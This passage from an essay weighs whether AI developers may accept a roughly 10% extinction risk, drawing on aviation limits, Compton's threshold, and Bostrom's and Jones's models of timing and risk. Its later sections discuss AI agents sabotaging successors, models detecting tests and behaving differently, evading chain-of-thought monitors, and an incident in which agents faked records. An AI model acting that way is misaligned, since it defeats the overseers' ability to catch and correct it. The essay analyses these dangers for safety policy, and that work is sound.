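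All these measures express the danger to one person and leave out how many people would die together. Aviation regulators do account for severity, by allowing failures with milder effects to be more likely. If they extended that principle from a plane with 300 people to a planet with eight billion, the acceptable probability would be far below one in a billion.

On the other hand, regulators may set stricter limits than morality requires. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that flying may be safer than is best for society. With looser rules, fares would fall, more people would fly instead of driving, and fewer people might die overall. Public fear may also have made the rules stricter. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why they think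 planes are dangerous compared with cars. Perhaps it would be morally acceptable to fly a plane a hundred times more dangerous than regulators allow. A ten-hour flight on it would still have only a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing.

### Compton's threshold

The closest precedent for a limit on extinction risk comes from the Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the physicist Arthur Compton decided, before anyone had done the calculations, that he would leave the project if the probability was above three in a million. Above that level, he thought it better to risk letting the Nazis get the bomb first. His threshold is harder to dismiss than an airline's because he set it during a war against a rival he had good reason to fear. Even LeCun's ceiling of 0.01%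 for the risk from AI is about 33 times Compton's limit.

It is much less clear that the project respected the threshold. Häggström recounts that three physicists found ignition very unlikely, but their 1946 report still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking. By then, the first bomb had already exploded, in July 1945. He compares this to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

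Predictions can be wrong even when the physics is well understood. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. An estimate of the risk of igniting the atmosphere has to include the chance that the calculation is wrong, and it is hard to be 99.9997% sure of any complicated calculation. So it may have been impossible to show that the bomb met Compton's limit. A developer could fairly object that three in a million is too strict a limit, but that objection doesn't help a developer whose own estimate of the risk is one in ten.

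### How AI differs from a flight

Airline passengers choose to fly, and NASA's astronauts volunteer. Nobody has asked the eight billion people whom superintelligence might kill whether they accept the risk, and they can't opt out. They are more like people who live under a flight path than passengers. This makes the case against the developer stronger.

The most common objection is that estimates of AI risk lack the kind of data behind aviation's figures. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from over a century of safety data, whereas estimates of extinction from AI are "a hunch with a percent sign". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made a similar complaint about the New York Times essay, adding that flight safety also rests on well-understood physics.

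They are right that multiples like 100,000 look far more exact than they are, but that doesn't mean a developer may proceed. In aviation, designers have to show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers. The FAA's 1988 guidance tells them to assume that a combination of failures will happen unless they can show that it is extremely improbable. If engineers told a pilot that nobody understood the plane well enough to calculate its chance of crashing, the pilot would have one more reason to stay on the ground. Häggström likewise thinks it is up to AI developers to show convincingly that the risk is small.

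This reply works only if there is some reason to take the danger seriously. If anyone's hunch were enough to halt a technology until its makers had proved it safe, very few technologies would ever be developed. There is reason to take the danger from AI seriously, because the warnings come from the people who know the systems best and because agents have already done damage that no one asked them to do.

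The comparison with a plane is weakest when it comes to the harm done by waiting. Grounding a plane delays its passengers by a day or so, and they can take another one. A long delay in AI could lead to deaths, if AI would have cured diseases in the meantime. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks that people often consider the wrong alternative when they weigh this harm. In *doom as a bad method not a utopia*, a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she considers people who see a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of utopia and conclude that AI is worth it. She compares them to someone who drives to a new job at 200mph, with a 10% chance of dying on the way, because there is a 30% chance that the job will transform their life. The right comparison is with driving there at a normal speed. Her point holds only if there is a slower, safer way to reach the same benefits.

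If a pilot refuses to fly, the plane usually stays on the ground, at least until someone has inspected it. But a rival may respond to one AI developer's refusal by building a less safe system that exposes the same people to more risk.

Finally, a pilot makes one big decision, because a plane can't stop in midair. A developer makes a series of decisions about training, testing and release, and can stop between them. Hubinger considers present models low-risk, so a developer could argue that it can continue for now and stop before its models become too dangerous. But nobody knows at what point that would happen, and Häggström explains why testing may not reveal it. A sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from the testers, and they have to run a model to test it, so some of the danger comes before the results.

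### Surgery instead of flying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects such comparisons. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. In his example, a patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live for several more months without a bypass operation, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation could kill the patient, but if it succeeds, the patient will have many healthy years. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might be able to cure disease and aging. He calculates that for people alive today, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

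Bostrom is right to insist on considering both the gains and the losses, as Häggström grants in *full speed ahead*. The plane comparison leaves out the gains. Whether surgery is a better comparison depends on several questions that people can investigate or at least argue about.

The answer depends partly on how ill the patient is. At 170,000 deaths a day, slightly less than 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years adds about one percentage point a year, which would more than double the average person's chance of dying. Bostrom puts the yearly risk for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country at 0.05% to 0.08%, so the same addition would multiply that person's risk more than tenfold. It would change little for a 95-year-old. Bostrom's single patient stands for eight billion people, many of them healthy, and he accepts that the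 old and the sick should want superintelligence earlier than the young and healthy do.

The surgery comparison also fits individual people better than it fits humanity as a whole. Everyone alive today will die without a radical medical breakthrough, but their descendants will live on unless humanity goes extinct. In this paper, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. Someone who also counts future generations will find the comparison convincing only if humanity faces a serious danger of extinction without AI. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* calls that danger "vanishingly small for the foreseeable future", but Bostrom expects the risk from other technologies to grow.

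Bostrom says the patient's choice also depends on whether a better surgeon is on the way, how much risk the patient will tolerate, and how much better life would be after a cure. A patient with months to live can't wait ten years for a safer technique, but one with decades left can, and should if surgeons are improving quickly. Even Bostrom's patient might do well to wait a few years if researchers would make AI much safer in that time, but if they would learn almost nothing, people would die during the delay for little gain in safety.

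AI developers can also be compared with surgeons. Patients accept dangerous operations from surgeons who can describe the procedure and have usually done it before. Hubinger admits that there is no plan yet for alignment. A surgeon who admitted the same about an operation, and who put the chance of death above one in ten, would persuade few patients by pointing out that the disease is also fatal.

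Even if all these facts favored surgery, they would show only that a well-informed patient might choose it. The comparison with surgery is therefore a good reply to the question about the passenger, since some passengers have strong reasons to board. The question about the pilot is different, because a surgeon may not operate on people who have not agreed, however good the odds, and certainly may not operate on the healthy to save the sick. Bostrom does not claim to have settled this. He says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, partly because attempts to change the timing of superintelligence have other consequences.

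### When is it acceptable to put others at risk without asking?

A rule against ever imposing a risk without consent would be impossible to follow. As Häggström points out, even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. Häggström would not object if the taxi driver suggested a maneuver with a 10^-30 chance of killing everyone in the car.

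Giving everyone affected a veto would not work either. In medicine, informed consent means the patient can refuse. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that an arrangement without a right to opt out is not informed consent. But if each of eight billion people could opt out of a project that affects them all, any one of them could stop it, and technological progress would end.

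Driving is a better guide than the pilot to when people may expose others to danger. Every driver puts strangers at risk without asking them, and hardly anybody thinks this is wrong if the driver is careful. The risk on each trip is tiny, most of the strangers also drive or depend on people who do, elected governments have set rules on speed and alcohol, and insurers compensate the injured. A driver who speeds through a town can't justify it by the benefits of cars, because people could have those benefits without the speeding.

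Building superintelligence at a 10% risk does badly by these standards, although people everywhere might share in the benefits. A farmer in Kenya does not put AI researchers in any comparable danger, no government has decided how much extinction risk a company may impose, and nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. If Grace is right that a slower route leads to the same benefits, developers who take the faster one are like the speeding driver.

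People disagree widely about how large a risk of extinction could be acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He does not treat this figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to notorious puzzles. If this method were always valid, the tiny risk of crossing a street might be unacceptable too. These puzzles do not justify a 10% risk, which is not tiny and amounts to 800 million deaths on average.

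The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an unusually high risk of extinction for the sake of AI. According to Häggström, Aaronson calls the highest such risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Hubinger's estimate is more than five times Aaronson's limit.

A limit like Aaronson's has to apply to the total risk, not to each new model. Häggström notes that if OpenAI accepted a 2% risk for one release and then for the next, and its competitors did the same, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, if the risks are independent). The risks are probably not independent, since a model that has done no harm is some evidence that a similar one won't either. But a developer that considers only the next release could find the risk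 acceptable every time and still take a very large total risk.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that humanity should refuse every increase in extinction risk, starting now, because anyone who accepts such a risk once will accept it again, until extinction is almost certain. The essay allows exceptions if AI reduces other extinction risks by enough or if the alternative is a fate worse than extinction. But the argument is still too strong, because repeated risks don't make extinction almost certain if they shrink fast enough. If the first decision carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%. A commenter adds that a successful superintelligence might make the world safe enough that nobody would have to take such a risk again. Capping the total risk makes more sense than refusing every increase, and it gives developers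 a reason to show how the risk will fall from one model to the next.

Supporters of AI can reply that people with terminal illnesses haven't consented to a pause either, and that some of them might die because of it. That harm matters, but it doesn't give them a right to put everyone else at risk. A patient who needs an experimental treatment can't demand that the hospital provide it if there is a one-in-ten chance that it will kill everyone in the city. The patient's claim gets stronger as the risk to others gets smaller, and at some point the others would be wrong to refuse.

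Somebody has to decide where that point is. Since individual vetoes are unworkable, Häggström thinks developers need the population's collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that "we have none of this". Even in an ideal American election, well over nine in ten of the people at risk could not vote, because they live in other countries.

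## Could the benefits of AI justify taking the risk?

The main harm of a pause is that people would die during it of diseases that AI could have cured. Even if they have no right to endanger everyone else, their lives count, and a pause that caused more deaths than it prevented would be hard to defend as a safety measure. Whether a pause would do that depends partly on facts about medicine and safety research, and partly on whether we also count people who haven't been born yet.

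### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.7%. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year pause would then cost about 60 million lives. Extinction would cost 8.2 billion, so lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. For people now alive, the pause is worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points, for instance from 10% to below 9.3%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the 60 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

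Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% would therefore want a one-year pause if researchers could use it to remove about a fourteenth of the risk. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01% should reject the pause even if it eliminated the risk, because 0.01% of humanity is about as many people as die in five days.

The break-even point moves a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
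|---|---|
| One-year pause; AI would prevent all deaths | 0.7 points |
| One-year pause; AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.4 points |
| One-year pause; AI would give each person it saves ten more years | 0.2 points |
| Ten-year pause; AI would prevent all deaths | 7 points |
| One-year pause with a 5% chance of never ending; AI would prevent all deaths | more than 5 points |

The third row measures years of life instead of lives. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI could give them ten more years each, they would lose those ten years in a pause, a quarter of the roughly 40 years the average person would lose from extinction. If AI could make them young again, they would lose far more from a pause, and the figure would return to about 0.7.

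A ten-year pause would have to reduce a 10% risk to about 3% to make up for the deaths during the pause. A pause longer than about fourteen years would not make up for them even if it removed the risk completely.

If superintelligence could design cures for diseases, a one-year pause would delay those cures by a year, and the people they would have saved in that year would die. This is true even if the cures would arrive long after superintelligence, perhaps ten years later, because clinical trials take years. However, medical researchers could keep using existing models during a pause, and the pause would cause no further deaths from any disease they cured that way.

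### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom makes this kind of calculation in much more detail in the 2026 paper that compares superintelligence to risky surgery. He puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, launching it now gives people more years on average than never launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

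These limits are of little use for judging a pause, because they compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom himself told a reader who objected to the 97% that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. His main model compares launching now with launching later. During each year of waiting some people die, but safety researchers reduce the remaining risk by a fixed proportion. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

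(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after it (1 in 1,400), and r measures the speed of safety progress. If researchers cut the risk by 10% a year, say from 20% to 18% in the first year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Anyone who starts below the threshold should launch at once.

The table gives the best delay for several starting risks. Bostrom has no column for 10%, but his formula gives one.

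| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

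The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and if it goes very fast, only a short delay is needed.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. When he values each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from 8 months to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. Assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good shortens the delay again. He also allows for people valuing their tenth century of life less than their first. Even in this more cautious version, with all these changes combined, the best policy can involve launching with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is 1.1 years and the risk at launch is 18%. If it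 starts at 50%, the best delay is about eight years and the risk at launch is 21%.

If society also gives extra weight to people who are worse off, such as the old, the sick and the poor, the best date is even earlier.

In another version, Bostrom distinguishes the time before developers can build the dangerous system from the time after. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the real system to study and can use it to help them. In one scenario, researchers reduce the risk by 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the starting risk is 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the system would normally be five years away but developers could get it sooner by hurrying, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

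Bostrom is therefore arguing more against pausing now than against pausing at all. His argument depends on a burst of safety progress that he expects at the end of development, and he gives reasons for expecting it but no data. A late pause also requires developers to recognize the right moment and stop when they already have the most valuable technology ever built. Bostrom adds a version in which they test the system as they go, launching early if it passes and waiting if it fails. But the tests he imagines usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and he notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

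### Does the model fit the people it is about?

Assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. This rate gives people the right number of remaining years on average, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year instead of 60 million. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so most people now alive will not die for decades.

Using the actual death rate of about 0.7% in Bostrom's formula changes the answer for short delays. With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting about five years. With a 20% risk, the best delay rises from 8 months to more than eleven years. These figures are slightly too high because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age, and for delays of several decades Bostrom's assumption is more accurate. But if a 10% risk falls by only 1%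 a year (a tenth of a percentage point at first), people now alive still do better without a pause, as Bostrom argues.

Bostrom grants that another way to live longer would change the result. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. Most people could then expect to live that long, and the wait would harm them less than a ten-year wait would now. A commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

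He also assumes that everyone gets the cures. Another commenter suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, which is not worth any noticeable risk of extinction. This case is extreme, since medicines have usually become cheaper, but anyone who doubts that all eight billion people would benefit should at least use a figure lower than 1,400 years.

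The model also leaves out fates worse than death. If AI left people alive but in misery or servitude, the loss would be greater than the 40 years Bostrom counts.

Other critics reject the way Bostrom measures people's interests. Häggström complains that Bostrom considers almost nothing except how long and how pleasant people's lives are, and ignores what they want. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. Jan Kulveit made a similar point on LessWrong, writing that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that love for one's children is a reason to wait, but love for one's parents is a reason to hurry. This answers the point about children fairly well but not the point about the world ending, which he conceded needs a separate analysis.

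He also said that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people, and that he was working out one part of a more complicated ethics. Häggström is not satisfied with this, because he thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first when politicians may act on it before the rest appears.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

AI could make people much richer as well as healthier. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much extinction risk that would be worth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses a standard formula for how well off a person is:

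u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is the person's annual consumption, with today's American average set to 1. The number γ, called risk aversion, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as c rises. When γ is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the fraction. Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times that person's annual consumption.

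With γ at 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A person on today's average income scores 6. Doubling that income raises the score to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of money can raise it to 7. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary of the paper for non-economists, gives the ceiling as 6.5 when γ is 3. Infinite wealth is therefore only slightly better than an ordinary American life, so it isn't worth a large risk to that life. If the formula uses a logarithm instead, the score has no ceiling, and a big enough increase in wealth can justify almost any gamble.

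Jones first imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up these risks for illustration. Society should keep the AI running as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, here 10, is greater than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, that value takes 40 years to reach 10. By then, people are 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance that they don't is one in three. With γ at 2, the value of life rises much faster, and society should switch the AI off after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

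He then considers an AI that carries a single risk of extinction, all at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% risk for infinite wealth follows from the scores. If incomes would otherwise stay at today's level forever, raising the score from 6 to 7 would be worth a one-in-seven (14%) risk. But Jones assumes that incomes would grow by 2% a year without AI, which halves the figure.

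Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable risk further because extra years don't lose value as people get richer. Surviving cancer and surviving AI both give people more years of life. Jones assumes AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Because he gives later years less weight, this makes a life worth only a third more, enough to justify a risk of up to 25%. The extra wealth raises the limit by a few more percentage points.

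Economists usually assume that γ is above 1. If it is 2 or more, wealth alone can't justify a 10% risk of extinction, however much of it AI creates. A developer who accepts Hubinger's estimate and defends continuing by pointing to AI's benefits therefore has to rely mainly on the medical ones. The answer also differs between people, because poor people have the most to gain from growth. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, compared with the average American's 6, so for that person the AI with a 2% yearly risk would be worth running.

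Jones's limits apply to a choice between using AI and doing without it. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work reduces the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk can't go any lower. A 10% risk could be below the limit in his table and still be too high if a short wait would bring it down to 5%.

### People who have not been born yet

A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of the population both give each person a 10% chance of dying, so they are equally bad to someone who cares only about his own survival. Jones treats them as equal, although he notes that many people feel they are not and that this could justify more caution. After the second disaster, more than seven billion people would still be alive and could have children and rebuild. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk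 vs growth* objected that Jones leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues gambling with it.

The best-known argument for counting future people is also by Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers what follows if everyone who might ever live counts equally. Delay would then lose an enormous amount, because a civilization that spread through space could support vastly more people than Earth does. But the resources for this will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of their value, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. If only people now alive count, the break-even calculation gives about sixteen months for the same cut.

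The two Bostrom papers are compatible because they count different people. Hardly anyone would hold either view in its pure form, and even a small concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. A commenter reran the 2026 model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. These people could still expect to live for about a thousand years.

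Some people think that only existing people matter. In the LessWrong discussion, one defender argued that this view isn't selfish, since it can be altruistic to help people who are suffering now before creating new happy ones. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend much less on the distant future than on their present citizens. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out, and that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily to the end. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked in the plainest way did not consider extinction uniquely bad. So not everyone shares the concern for future generations. But a view on which universal infertility would hardly matter is a weak basis for a decision that affects all of humanity.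 It also implies that any earlier generation should have risked its descendants' existence for a slim chance of immortality.

*Astronomical Waste* is just as hard to accept as a guide to policy. Taken literally, it would justify letting people die of curable diseases for a million years to make extinction slightly less likely. Häggström, who has also criticized Bostrom from the opposite direction, wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians acting on a similar claim of Bostrom's, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred million lives. A person can reject that kind of multiplication and still think the end of humanity would be much worse than eight billion separate deaths.

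Future generations can also be a reason to hurry, if humanity might die out from something else while it waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the danger from superintelligence. In such a model, humanity should wait until another year adds as much risk from other causes as it removes from AI. If pandemics, wars and other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a one-year pause has to cut AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a seventh of the cut needed to justify the pause for people now alive, if AI could prevent all deaths. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should be willing to take even bigger risks.

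### Later or never

One of Jones's results seems to conflict with all this. When he gives the future more weight and AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 91% instead of falling. This is because in his model AI lengthens the life of everyone who will ever be born, and the only alternative is that none of them ever gets those extra years. If humanity could have the same AI ten years later at a lower risk, nearly all those future people would still benefit, and accepting a 91% chance of extinction would be absurd.

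Grace's objection to the speeding driver applies here too, because a pause may only delay superintelligence. If developers build it after a three-year pause, roughly 2% of the people now alive will have died in the meantime, and the rest can still get whatever benefits it brings.

Whether a pause would end therefore matters a great deal. One danger Bostrom lists is that a brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban, which he compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a bit longer, and by the time they are old, others will have replaced them. For people now alive, a 5% chance of a permanent ban is about as bad as seven years of delay.

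A century-long ban would deny the benefits of advanced AI to nearly everyone alive today, but would only delay them for humanity as a whole. Someone who counts only existing people can support a pause of a few years, if each year reduces the risk by most of a percentage point, and still oppose the prohibition in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which could last for decades. Someone who also counts future generations can support both, as long as the prohibition can eventually end.

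## What would count as a credible safety plan, and does any developer have one?

A pause that lasts until developers have a credible safety plan could end next year or never, depending on what counts as one. Premise 3 says that frontier developers have no such plan. They have published many documents about safety, but most of these serve a different purpose.

### Agendas, frameworks and safety cases

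People use "safety plan" for at least three kinds of document. A *research agenda* lists the problems a developer wants to solve and the methods it will try. A *safety framework* sets out what the developer will do when a model reaches a given level of capability, such as adding safeguards or delaying release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given use. The equivalents for an airplane would be research into metal fatigue, a rule grounding planes with cracked wings, and the analysis that persuades a regulator to let a particular design carry passengers.

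A credible safety plan, as premise 3 uses the term, has to cover systems that nobody has built yet. A developer with such a plan could explain how it expects to make the safety case for each new system, why its research is likely to produce what those cases need, and what it will do if the research fails. A research agenda is not enough, because everything on it may fail. A framework may require adequate safeguards at some level of capability, but that doesn't mean anyone will have invented them by then. A safety case can be convincing, but only about the system it describes.

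### How a safety case works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains most of the parts of a safety case for one important danger, sabotage by a developer's own AI systems. If an AI company uses its own agents to write code and run experiments, an agent might hide a flaw in its successor's training or tamper with the successor's safety tests. The developer therefore needs to show that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

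It can support this claim with several arguments, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Argument | Evidence for it | How a more capable system could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't sabotage anything without someone noticing | Researchers tell copies of the agent to try, and the copies fail | It has the ability |
| The company would catch the agent and stop it | Limits on access, code review, and monitors that catch planted attempts | It finds a method that nobody planted |
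| The agent has no tendency to sabotage | Good behavior in tests, and studies of the model's inner workings | It recognizes the tests and behaves well during them |

Anthropic expects a safety case to be fairly simple at first, because the developer can rely mostly on what its AI cannot do. As the AI improves, the developer has to rely more on other arguments.

An example with invented numbers shows how the arguments fit together. If testers give the agent 3,000 chances to sabotage something and it never does, they can be about 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than one in 1,000 similar situations. An agent that handles a million such tasks could still attempt sabotage hundreds of times, so the developer also has to show that it would catch those attempts. If its monitors catch 99% of attempts and the company shuts the agent down the first time it is caught, the agent has a 1% chance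 of succeeding before then. If staff instead block each attempt they catch and let the agent continue, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A good safety case has to cover what people will do after an alarm. Before the Hugging Face incident, one of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' messages, but the company missed their significance. A reviewer who looked only at how often monitors raised an alarm would not have found that weakness.

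### When the system is more capable than its evaluators

The argument from inability is the easiest to check, but it will be the first to fail. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. That month, Anthropic (2026) decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below this threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgments than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Nobody could make this argument about a superintelligence, which by definition would be better at sabotage than the best humans.

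Monitoring is also becoming less reliable, according to *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI's tests indicate that it can rely less and less on its main method, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which models write out their reasoning before they act and developers read it, usually with the help of other AI. As long as training rewards only the result, a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything out. Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a model's internals will help.

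If developers can't count on stopping a dangerous system, they have to show that it won't try to do harm. The difficulty is generalization, which is how a model extends what it learned in training to situations unlike its training. Pachocki notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept to a rule against manipulating people, but not to the spirit of the other values OpenAI had taught them. He writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, so they have to test each model.

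Tests are poor evidence of safety if the model can detect that it is being tested. David Robinson, who had left OpenAI after three and a half years, wrote about this problem in The Atlantic in October 2026. AFP's *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員* (2026) reports his warning that models are getting better at detecting tests and might deceive developers by behaving differently in real use. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard on sabotage, but says it can't guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

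The most serious problem is that once AI systems do most of the research at an AI company, they will also do much of the research on whether they are safe. Anthropic recommends that safety arguments at that stage meet "very high evidentiary standards" and account for the possibility that AI has manipulated much of the key evidence. It does not explain how anyone could meet those standards. The investigators of the July incident already faced a mild form of this problem, because they had to read faked records with the help of unreliable AI agents.

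People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves, such as a long mathematical proof. They might be able to check a superintelligence's safety in the same way, but a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has an exact definition of a safe superintelligence. Robinson complains that the industry has not even managed to define alignment.

### What the developers have published

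Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, released in July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to alone. For AI that automates research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. It also plans to assess its models' tendencies systematically and pursue unusual security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. Its recommendations for the industry include making a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

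These measures apply once Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The second condition is stricter than it sounds, because doubled speed means two years' progress in one. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, by Anthropic's combined measure of computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold.

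Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering how its models might cause a catastrophe, what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. These reports are close to safety cases for its present models. But Anthropic also weighs the remaining risk against the benefits, so it could conclude that a model is dangerous and still worth building. That conclusion is incompatible with a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe enough.

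Anthropic has an agenda for making superintelligence safe. Amodei hopes that by 2027 interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, will reliably detect most problems in a model. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, proposes overlapping layers of tests and corrections, which he calls "bumpers". Neither explains what would happen if a problem went undetected in a system that people could no longer stop. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give highly specific details of which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed.

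OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and was still current in June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" capability level. It applied this rule to GPT-5 after an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, found that the model's reasoning version had reached that level. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards" that would meet a Critical standard.

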